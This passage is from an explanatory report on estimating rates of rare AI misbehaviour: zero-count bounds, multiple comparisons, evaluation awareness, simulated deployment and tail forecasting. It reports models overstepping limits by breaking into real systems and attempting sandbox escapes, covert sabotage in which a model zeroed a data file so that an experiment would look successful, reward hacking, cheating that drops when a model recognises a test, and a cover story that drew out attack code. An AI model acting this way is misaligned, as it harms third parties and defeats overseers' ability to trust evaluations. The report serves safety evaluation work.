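| Transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Cybersecurity transcripts in the first search | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated replication with Claude Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 | 4 in 5 |

In the replication, the only solution was outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving a person, so the 82% covers more than break-ins. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 took such an action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

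An overall break-in rate of one in 69 million can be consistent with a rate of four in five in a dangerous situation, because the overall rate is the rate in that situation multiplied by how often the situation comes up. If models broke in during 80% of runs in that situation, seven break-ins would require only about nine such runs. The seven break-ins could also have come from thousands of such runs in which models nearly always stopped. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires a count of the runs in which the exercise had no permitted solution and the real internet was open.

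At a rate of one break-in per 69 million episodes, a developer would expect about 15 break-ins in a billion episodes of use. But if one episode in a million put the model in a situation where it broke in 80% of the time, there would be about 800 break-ins.

Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have extra safeguards. In an earlier statement, Anthropic said that cybersecurity tests push models to be persistent and find creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The dangerous situation may therefore be rarer in use than in testing. That is a good reason to expect few break-ins by released models, but the rate of seven in 481 million adds no support to it, because the reasoning depends on knowing what the dangerous situation is.

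A milder behaviour followed the same pattern during training. In about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. Most of these episodes came from certain tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried things such as guessing large numbers of passwords. In the task families that Anthropic sampled, the rate was 0.65% early in training and fell to 0.14% later.

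### What the tests before release missed

Anthropic regularly ran cybersecurity exercises in its audits before release, but the audits gave no warning of the break-ins. It had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Clean results from the other exercises could not show what a model would do in that situation, though a tester who grouped them all together would have thought the category well covered. Anthropic has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

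Results from one simulated scenario often don't carry over even to a fairly similar one. The table shows how four models did in three scenarios that Anthropic based on recent incidents. In the third, a model could solve its task only by attacking a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempts to escape the sandbox | Attacks on the simulated Hugging Face |
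|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A tester who used only the Hugging Face scenario would have reported zero cases for all four models. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape the sandbox, but it did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. The ranking of the models also changed between scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely of the four to attempt an escape, but the least likely to do severe harm in the first scenario.

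These percentages are also an uncertain guide to real use because the replications are simulations. Anthropic used an automated auditor designed to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would give. In every run where a model did severe harm, its output also indicated a belief that the situation was fake in some way. That belief is correct in a simulation, which makes the harm less worrying than it would be on a real network. But Claude Mythos 5's output had also described real systems as a simulation while it was attacking them, so the belief can't excuse all of the harm.

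*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which models from several developers were each put to work in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment would appear to succeed while doing nothing. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once in 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

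By the exact formula, 20 clean runs give each of those ten models an upper bound of about 14% in this scenario. The bound is even weaker evidence about other scenarios, because Lynch and colleagues developed this one by testing versions on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate in a model may only mean that they didn't find the version most likely to trigger the behaviour in it. Testers who adjust a scenario until one model fails learn a lot about that model, but they haven't searched as hard for failures in the others.

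How a request is presented can matter as much as its content. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. The rule of three puts its rate of compliance with such requests below 2%. But when outside researchers had an automated auditor hold long conversations with the same model, the model wrote about 600 lines of working code for attacking industrial control systems after the auditor presented the work as training.

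Both results can be correct. The 2% bound applies to the 150 requests and others like them, not to a persistent user who supplies a cover story over many messages. The researchers' result doesn't give a rate for that situation either, because their auditor was looking for failures. It does show that the "150 out of 150" result can't be generalised to all malicious coding.

### When a model recognises a test

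Even if a test exactly copies the mix of situations in real use, its result can mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently. Then pᵢ differs between the test and real use, and 3c/N is no longer a valid upper bound, even when c is 1. If the model misbehaves five times as often in use as in an otherwise identical test, the upper bound must be five times as high. A model that recognised every test and never misbehaved in one would produce a zero count whatever it did in use.

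Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), twelve models judged transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each commercial developer's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

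In one experiment by Li and colleagues, six models also mislabelled real conversations as tests about half the time, on average, when asked. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on recognition, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They did not measure whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves.

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in all of them. The paper also describes how an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a new model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which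 covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of this awareness was measured.

The meaning of a zero count depends on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 12, 2026) highlights figures on this from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator model with access to the tested model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model decided whether a sense of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

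cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or in which direction. Without that, a reader can't correct an upper bound. One cautious approach would be to discard the 43% entirely, which raises the bound from 3/N to about 5.3/N. That seems like a small correction, but the discarded transcripts may include most of the extreme situations, since these often look staged. The remaining 57% could then contain few of the situations in which the dangerous behaviour was likely.

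*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from the same week that suggests how large the effect can be. The experiment used a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If recognising a test reduced a dangerous behaviour by the same factor as Fable 5.2's cheating, the upper bound on its rate in real use would be about five times the one calculated from the test.

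peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single task. But the same model had cheated almost never on nearly all the other tasks built to tempt it, and then cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. Someone who had tested it only on the purpose-built tasks could easily have concluded that it had stopped cheating.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in use. When models behave worse in tests, a zero count is a cautious result, because the behaviour should be even rarer in use. But Hsu and Arnesen measured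 average success on fairly common decisions, and a model could do better in use on average and still do worse in a few rare situations.

In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. This may help explain the drop in Claude Fable 5.2's cheating, because the added line mentioned both a benchmark and that it measured behaviour. A model can pass a safety test because it correctly guesses the test's purpose, and may fail if it thinks the test is about finishing the task at any cost.

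Anthropic's replays of the break-ins also show that different models respond to different cues. Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised that its target was a real company and stopped its attack. The model stopped again in only 5.5% of the replays. It never stopped when researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. Claude Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real, so further evidence made almost no difference. It acted against the target in about 69% of unedited replays, in 23% after a notice that access was not permitted, and in none after the user explicitly prohibited it.

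A tester can't measure any of these effects if the dangerous behaviour never occurs in the test, because the count stays at zero whether signs of testing are added or removed. The tester has to estimate them from a milder behaviour or a worse-behaved model, as with the correlation between repeated episodes. Running more episodes may not help either. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits how much a tester can learn about the model from all the results together.

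### Tests built from real use

One way to address this is to make tests more like real use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, recommends doing so, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. The most direct way to get realistic situations is to take them from the records of an earlier model.

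In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour in four releases of GPT-5 models. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model to measure how accurate the forecasts had been.

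This deals with both problems. The sample has nearly the same mix of situations as real use, so c stays close to 1 as long as people go on using the new model in much the same way. Because real users wrote the messages, the new model thought it was in a test about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in ordinary tests.

The simulation's forecasts were much better than those from prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the chosen prompts. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

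The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking, but the rate in real use was 35.2. At the simulated rate, a tester who replayed 100,000 conversations would have had an 18% chance of seeing no cases. If the tester saw none, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the true rate, even though the test situations came from real use.

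Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that didn't respond as they would in use, rather than to the mix of conversations. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers expect better engineering to fix much of the problem, but for now it is a serious limitation for agents, because their behaviour depends heavily on what their tools return.

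The method also leaves out some kinds of use. The main study excluded business accounts, access through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, and each test covered a single reply. Anthropic's break-ins happened in runs of about 10 to 34 hours, in cybersecurity exercises with reduced safeguards. A simulation built from ordinary chats would have contained nothing like them. A developer could instead replay long agent runs, but only if it had records of them and could reproduce the systems the agent had used.

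Outside testers usually can't see a developer's records, but they can use public collections of conversations instead. Williams and colleagues found that these gave weaker but still useful forecasts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) presents simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and audits that search for failures.

Monitoring real use after release removes the need for tests that imitate it. If a developer checks N episodes chosen at random from real use and finds nothing, 3/N is an upper bound on the rate of the behaviour in real use over that period, subject to the scanner's sensitivity. The bound stops being valid when people start using the model for new things, and monitoring comes too late for any behaviour that the developer could not accept even once.

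## Checking many behaviours and many models

The bounds so far apply to one behaviour in one model. Developers usually check for dozens of behaviours and repeat the checks for every new model. With so many checks, chance alone will lead them to miss some behaviours and see others for the first time.

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and they usually worry about false alarms. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests for effects that don't exist. At the usual 5% threshold, about three will look significant by chance. When testers hope for zero counts, the same problem can falsely reassure them, because across many tests some behaviours that a model does produce are likely to go unobserved by chance.

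Suppose a developer tests for 50 behaviours, using N separate episodes for each, and every behaviour really occurs at a rate just above 3/N. Each one has about a 5% chance of a zero count. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one zero count is

1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92

and on average there will be two or three. With 10,000 episodes per behaviour, the developer would record about 150 occurrences in total, yet it could truthfully write that it never saw two or three of the behaviours. The rule of three would give each of those an upper bound that is too low. Someone who reads only about the clean results can't detect this without knowing how many behaviours the developer checked.

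### A bound for each behaviour

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the behaviours, so each of the 50 gets 0.1%. The chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. In the derivation of the rule of three, 0.05/50 replaces 0.05:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05/50

For small p, this gives

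p = ln(50/0.05)/N = 6.9/N

| Behaviours checked | Upper bound for each | Bound for 10,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/N | 0.030% |
| 10 | 5.3/N | 0.053% |
| 50 | 6.9/N | 0.069% |
| 1,000 | 9.9/N | 0.099% |

The bound rises slowly with the number of behaviours checked, so a developer that checks 1,000 behaviours needs only about 3.3 times as many episodes for each as one that checks a single behaviour. All 50 bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the developer can publish whichever ones it likes. But the number of behaviours in the formula has to include every one the developer checked, even those it leaves out of the report.

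Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections of this kind for testing several capabilities at once. Kaur proposes a reporting template with more than 20 fields, which a developer fills in for each category of harm, but no field records how many categories were tested. A developer could test 50 categories, report only the three where chance produced the most favourable results, and still complete the template correctly.

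### When every count is zero

If none of the 50 behaviours ever occurs, the developer can make a much stronger claim. The chance of a completely clean record is

(1 − p₁)^N × (1 − p₂)^N × … × (1 − p₅₀)^N

which is at most e^(−N × S), where S is the sum of the 50 rates. If S is above 3/N, this chance is below 5%. A developer that makes a claim only when every count is zero can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that all 50 rates *together* add up to no more than 3/N. There is no further penalty for checking 50 behaviours because only one result, the completely clean record, leads to a claim. Each single rate must also be below 3/N, since it can't exceed the sum.

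This derivation assumes separate episodes for each behaviour. If the developer instead searches the same N episodes for all 50 behaviours, the 3/N bound applies to the share of episodes that contain at least one behaviour. The 50 rates could add up to more than 3/N if a bad episode tends to contain several behaviours, but no single rate could exceed 3/N.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derived a bound of this kind for software such as the protection systems of nuclear power stations, where engineers sometimes have to test the components separately. If component i passes nᵢ tests without a failure, then

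n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … ≤ 3

If a system fails whenever any component does, the worst case is that all the risk lies in the component with the fewest tests. Similarly, suppose a developer tests 49 behaviours 10,000 times each and a 50th only 1,000 times, and observes none of them. The upper bound on the sum of their rates is then 0.3%, compared with 0.03% if all 50 had been tested 10,000 times.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI agent that must pass several stages to complete a dangerous task. In one example, testers start the agent ten times at each of four stages, and it fails all 40 attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the first stage, they can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure,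 the same claim holds for only 10 attempts.

Separate Bonferroni bounds would be much weaker here. They would allow a success rate of about 40% at each stage, and so a 2.5% chance of passing all four in a row, which is above the 1% limit. The joint bound is tighter because it rules out all four rates being that high at once.

If any behaviour occurs, the joint 3/N bound no longer applies, even to the combined rate of the behaviours that did not occur. Suppose each of the 50 has a true rate of 1 in 100,000 and the developer runs 10,000 episodes for each. The developer will typically observe about five of the behaviours. The other 45 have a combined rate of 4.5 in 10,000, so a bound of 3 in 10,000 on them would be too low, as it would be in almost every such test.

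Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that the tester needs a new calculation if the results influenced the choice of behaviours, or if the rule also allows a claim after a behaviour has occurred. One valid approach is to always report a bound based on the total number of occurrences. If there are five occurrences in total across the 50 behaviours, the sum of the 50 rates is below about 10.5/N.

### Allowing a share of errors

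A less strict standard is to control the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of errors among the findings that a tester reports. If k of the 50 behaviours have zero counts and the tests are independent, the tester can give each of those k an upper bound of

ln(50/(0.05k))/N

On average, at most 5% of the bounds reported this way will be wrong. The bound is 6.9/N when only one behaviour was never observed, and falls to 3/N when none of them were observed.

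| Claim about 50 behaviours with N episodes each | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| One behaviour, named before the tests | 3.0/N |
| Each clean behaviour, with 95% confidence that no bound is wrong | 6.9/N |
| Each of 40 clean behaviours, with at most 5% of bounds wrong on average | 3.2/N |
| The sum of all 50 rates, claimed only if every count is zero | 3.0/N |

The false-discovery rate gives every error the same weight, whether the wrong bound is on rudeness or on self-exfiltration, so it is a poor standard when one particular error could be disastrous.

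### First occurrences

A developer that checks ten versions of a model for 50 behaviours, with 10,000 episodes for each combination, runs five million episodes. If every behaviour has a true rate of one in a million, the developer should expect about five occurrences and has a 99% chance of at least one. A judge model that wrongly flags one harmless episode in a million would add about five false flags, and a second judge would add its own. A report that a new version did something "for the first time" may therefore reflect only how many checks the developer ran.

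Researchers often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to decide which findings to believe. It controls the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false. Each finding has a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if only chance were at work. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The last finding whose p-value is below its limit counts as a discovery, and so do all the findings before it. Suppose the smallest p-values in 50 tests are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.02, and no later p-value is below its limit. The first three findings are then discoveries. The Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/m, would accept only the first.

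Some recent AI papers make such corrections. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether models' preferences are coherent, applies Benjamini–Hochberg across all its tests of a given model. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups its tests by the claim they support, with 16 main results in one group and 24 robustness checks in another. It reports results from both Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm's method, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that AI evaluations usually either give no measure of uncertainty or run statistics directly on LLM judges' raw scores.

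Skipping these steps can lead to many false findings. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems search other models for patterns of behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. The existing search methods they tried did no statistical testing. They tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that 40% to 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the method.

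Madras and colleagues then used half of each method's queries to find patterns and the other half to test them, and applied a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid when the tests are related. This brought the false-discovery rate down to around their 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Part of the loss arises because the variant corrects for a maximum number of patterns set in advance, even if fewer are tested. Madras and colleagues' own method adjusts to the number actually tested and found more true patterns at the same target.

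New queries are necessary because the data that suggested a pattern can't test it fairly. In the example with ten versions, a behaviour seen once in 10,000 test episodes appears to occur at a hundred times its true rate. The developer noticed it because it happened to occur in those episodes, so only new episodes can give an unbiased estimate.

Failing to reproduce a rare behaviour is weak evidence that the first case was a mistake. A hundred new queries have about a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 queries on average. The developer can learn more about whether the first case was real by reading its transcript.

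It also helps to define the behaviours before looking at any results, so a developer can't reach a zero count by narrowing a definition afterwards. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories and decision criteria in advance, which would also show readers how many categories there were.

### Can clean records from earlier models count?

Suppose three successive models each complete 10,000 episodes without the behaviour. Together they give 30,000 clean episodes and an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the *average* of the three rates, by the same reasoning as for 50 behaviours. But the newest model could account for the whole sum of the three rates, so its own upper bound is still 3 in 10,000. The older models' results can lower that bound only if the developer assumes that the models are alike in some way.

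A hierarchical model makes this assumption explicit by treating each AI model's rate as a draw from a common distribution, which is estimated from all the AI models together. An AI model's estimate moves towards the others if there is little data on it, and changes little if there is plenty. This is called partial pooling, because it lies between treating the AI models as identical and treating them as unrelated.

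*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends partial pooling, especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points. It adds that no separate correction for multiple comparisons is needed, because the statistical model estimates all the rates together. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical models, which use partial pooling, gave the most stable estimates on a benchmark of agent tasks but are still rarely used in AI evaluation.

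Partial pooling works well when the data show how much the groups differ. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted statistical models with and without pooling across five tasks, then chose a pooled one based on how well each predicted held-out data. If every AI model has a zero count, the counts show no variation to learn from, so the amount of pooling comes almost entirely from the analyst's prior.

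The main objection to pooling is that a new model may show the dangerous behaviour more often than its predecessors. Suppose a developer gives a 90% chance that its new model is as safe as the old ones, whose rate is negligible, and a 10% chance that a change in training has made it tamper with its reward in 1 of 10,000 episodes. After 10,000 clean episodes from the new model, the probability of the second case is still about 4%. Another million clean episodes from the old models wouldn't change this, because the developer already assumed that they were safe.

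Successive models can behave very differently. In the simulated sandbox exercise, Claude Mythos 5 often tried to escape and Claude Mythos 5.1 never did, so a rate pooled across the two would have been wrong for both.

Engineers face the same question whenever they replace safety software. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the failure-free records of earlier systems built by the same process as evidence about a new one. The industrial standard IEC 61508 is much stricter and accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this rule understandable but too strict, because small changes rarely greatly reduce a system's reliability.

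Their calculations also show the limits of an old safety record. In one example, an autonomous vehicle with no fatalities in one city moves to another, where the assessor is fairly confident that it will be at least as safe. At first, more fatality-free miles in the old city reduce the number needed in the new one. Beyond a certain point, further miles in the old city increase the number needed, without limit. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a vehicle that is very safe in the first city but unsafe in the second, and a huge fatality-free record in the first rules out most of the alternatives.

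We can't justify using the old system's reliability distribution as the prior for the new system, even if we are certain the new one is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that doing so gives overly optimistic predictions after testing. An improvement can turn a high failure rate, which a test would expose, into a lower one that the test could miss.

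For example, suppose an old model's rate of dangerous behaviour is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. If the old rate is 1 in 100, the new model's rate is 1 in 10,000. If the old rate is 1 in 100,000, the new model's rate is the same. After the new model completes 10,000 episodes without the behaviour, a developer who used the old model's distribution as a prior would be almost certain that the new model's rate is 1 in 100,000, but there is still a 29% chance that it is 1 in 10,000.

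### When correction hides a danger

Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the upper bound on how often an unobserved behaviour could occur, so the absence of the behaviour in testing is less reassuring. But the correction also means the developer needs stronger evidence before treating a finding as real, which makes signs of danger easier to dismiss.

Suppose a developer checks 50 behaviours and expects an average of 0.1 false flags for each. Under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.1%, a behaviour needs three flags to count as significant. If a model attempts self-exfiltration once per test on average and the judge catches every attempt, the developer has only about a 10% chance of seeing three or more flags for that behaviour. If it instead investigated every flag, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one real attempt and would have to read only about five false flags per test.

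*PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, gives a less extreme example. Models failed a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases under one set of conditions and in 1 of 72 under ordinary conditions. The p-value was 0.116 before Holm's correction and 0.579 after it. Neither value is significant, but the corrected one makes the difference look negligible, even though the 95% interval runs from a decrease of 0.6 percentage points to an increase of 15.7. The paper keeps the result as "hypothesis-generating", which seems right for a possible harm in such a small sample. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* also warns that a result that isn't significant after correction does not show that the effect is zero.

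Partial pooling can also hide a danger. If 49 behaviours never occur and one occurs twice, a statistical model that treats all 50 as similar will pull the estimated rate for that one towards zero.

A developer needs statistics to say how common a behaviour is or whether it has become more frequent, but doesn't need a statistically significant result before reading a transcript. If the transcript shows the model trying to copy its weights to an outside server, the attempt happened, however many other behaviours the developer was checking for.

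## Estimating rates too small to sample

Counting how often a dangerous behaviour occurs treats all episodes without it alike, even if the model came close to it in some of them. Testers can learn more from the same queries by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer contains the behaviour.

### Measuring a probability behind a clean answer

The simplest way to measure an elicitation probability is to repeat the same request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 more at temperature one. A judge model classified which answers were harmful.

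| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests that got only safe answers. But the judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms at a similar rate can't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

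Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and 10,000 clean answers to a query show only that its elicitation probability is below about 3 in 10,000. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can measure much smaller probabilities. The tester writes down a specific harmful sentence and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the sentence has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.2, the model would produce the sentence about once in 10 million answers. The tester can calculate this by running the model over the sentence once.

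However, the result covers only one wording, and the model could give the same information in many others. Jones and colleagues therefore used three measures. The first was the probability of a whole sentence, and the second was the probability of a key word in it, given the words before. The third was the share of sampled answers that contained the key word anywhere, which is closest to the real risk but needs repeated sampling.

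### Extending a line through the highest scores

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A larger set of queries will tend to contain worse ones, and Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, for which the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line at high scores:

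log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To find Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds, we set S equal to 1/n:

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper mistakenly prints this last formula with −b instead of +b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

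Suppose that the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The threshold's −log p then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.21. If the straight line continues, it falls by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| Share of queries | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million |
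| Top 0.1% | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% | 6.14 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| Top 0.0001% | 2.73 | 6.5% |

With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99.6% for the top 0.001%, and it wouldn't reproduce the two probabilities we started from. The error is probably only in the printed equation, since forecasts made with it would have been badly wrong.

Jones and colleagues use the line to make three forecasts. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which in this example is about 1.7% for 100,000 queries. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 50%, the line gives about one query in 2.4 billion. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one occurrence when the model answers each query once:

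1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In the example, the aggregate risk is about 12% for 100,000 queries and 74% for a million, even though the worst of the 100,000 would fail less than 2% of the time. A tester who ran 1,000 such queries once each would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate. The line gives an average rate of about 1.3 in a million. This estimate is far more precise than the 0.3% bound but, unlike the bound, depends on the line being right.

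### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. A model wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The researchers used random test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with those from a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

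In the second set of experiments, on misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned option: 41 about seeking power, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about self-exfiltration. Here the queries differed in their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts. The elicitation probability was the probability the model assigned to the misaligned option.

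The errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst query | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

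For misuse, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

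The errors for misaligned actions look tiny, partly because some system prompts in the test sets had already made the misaligned option more likely than the alternative. When no prompt had done so, which is when a developer needs a forecast, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. On random groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's choices in synthetic multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour when it can act freely. Picking "move my weights elsewhere" from two options is not an attempt at self-exfiltration, and a model that picks the harmless option might still attempt it.

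In a smaller experiment, the researchers measured elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecast's average error for the worst query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in the test. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted this three times out of four.

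All these checks used sets of at most 100,000 distinct queries. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, because that takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six factors of ten, and they tested extrapolation over at most three.

### When the tail is not smooth

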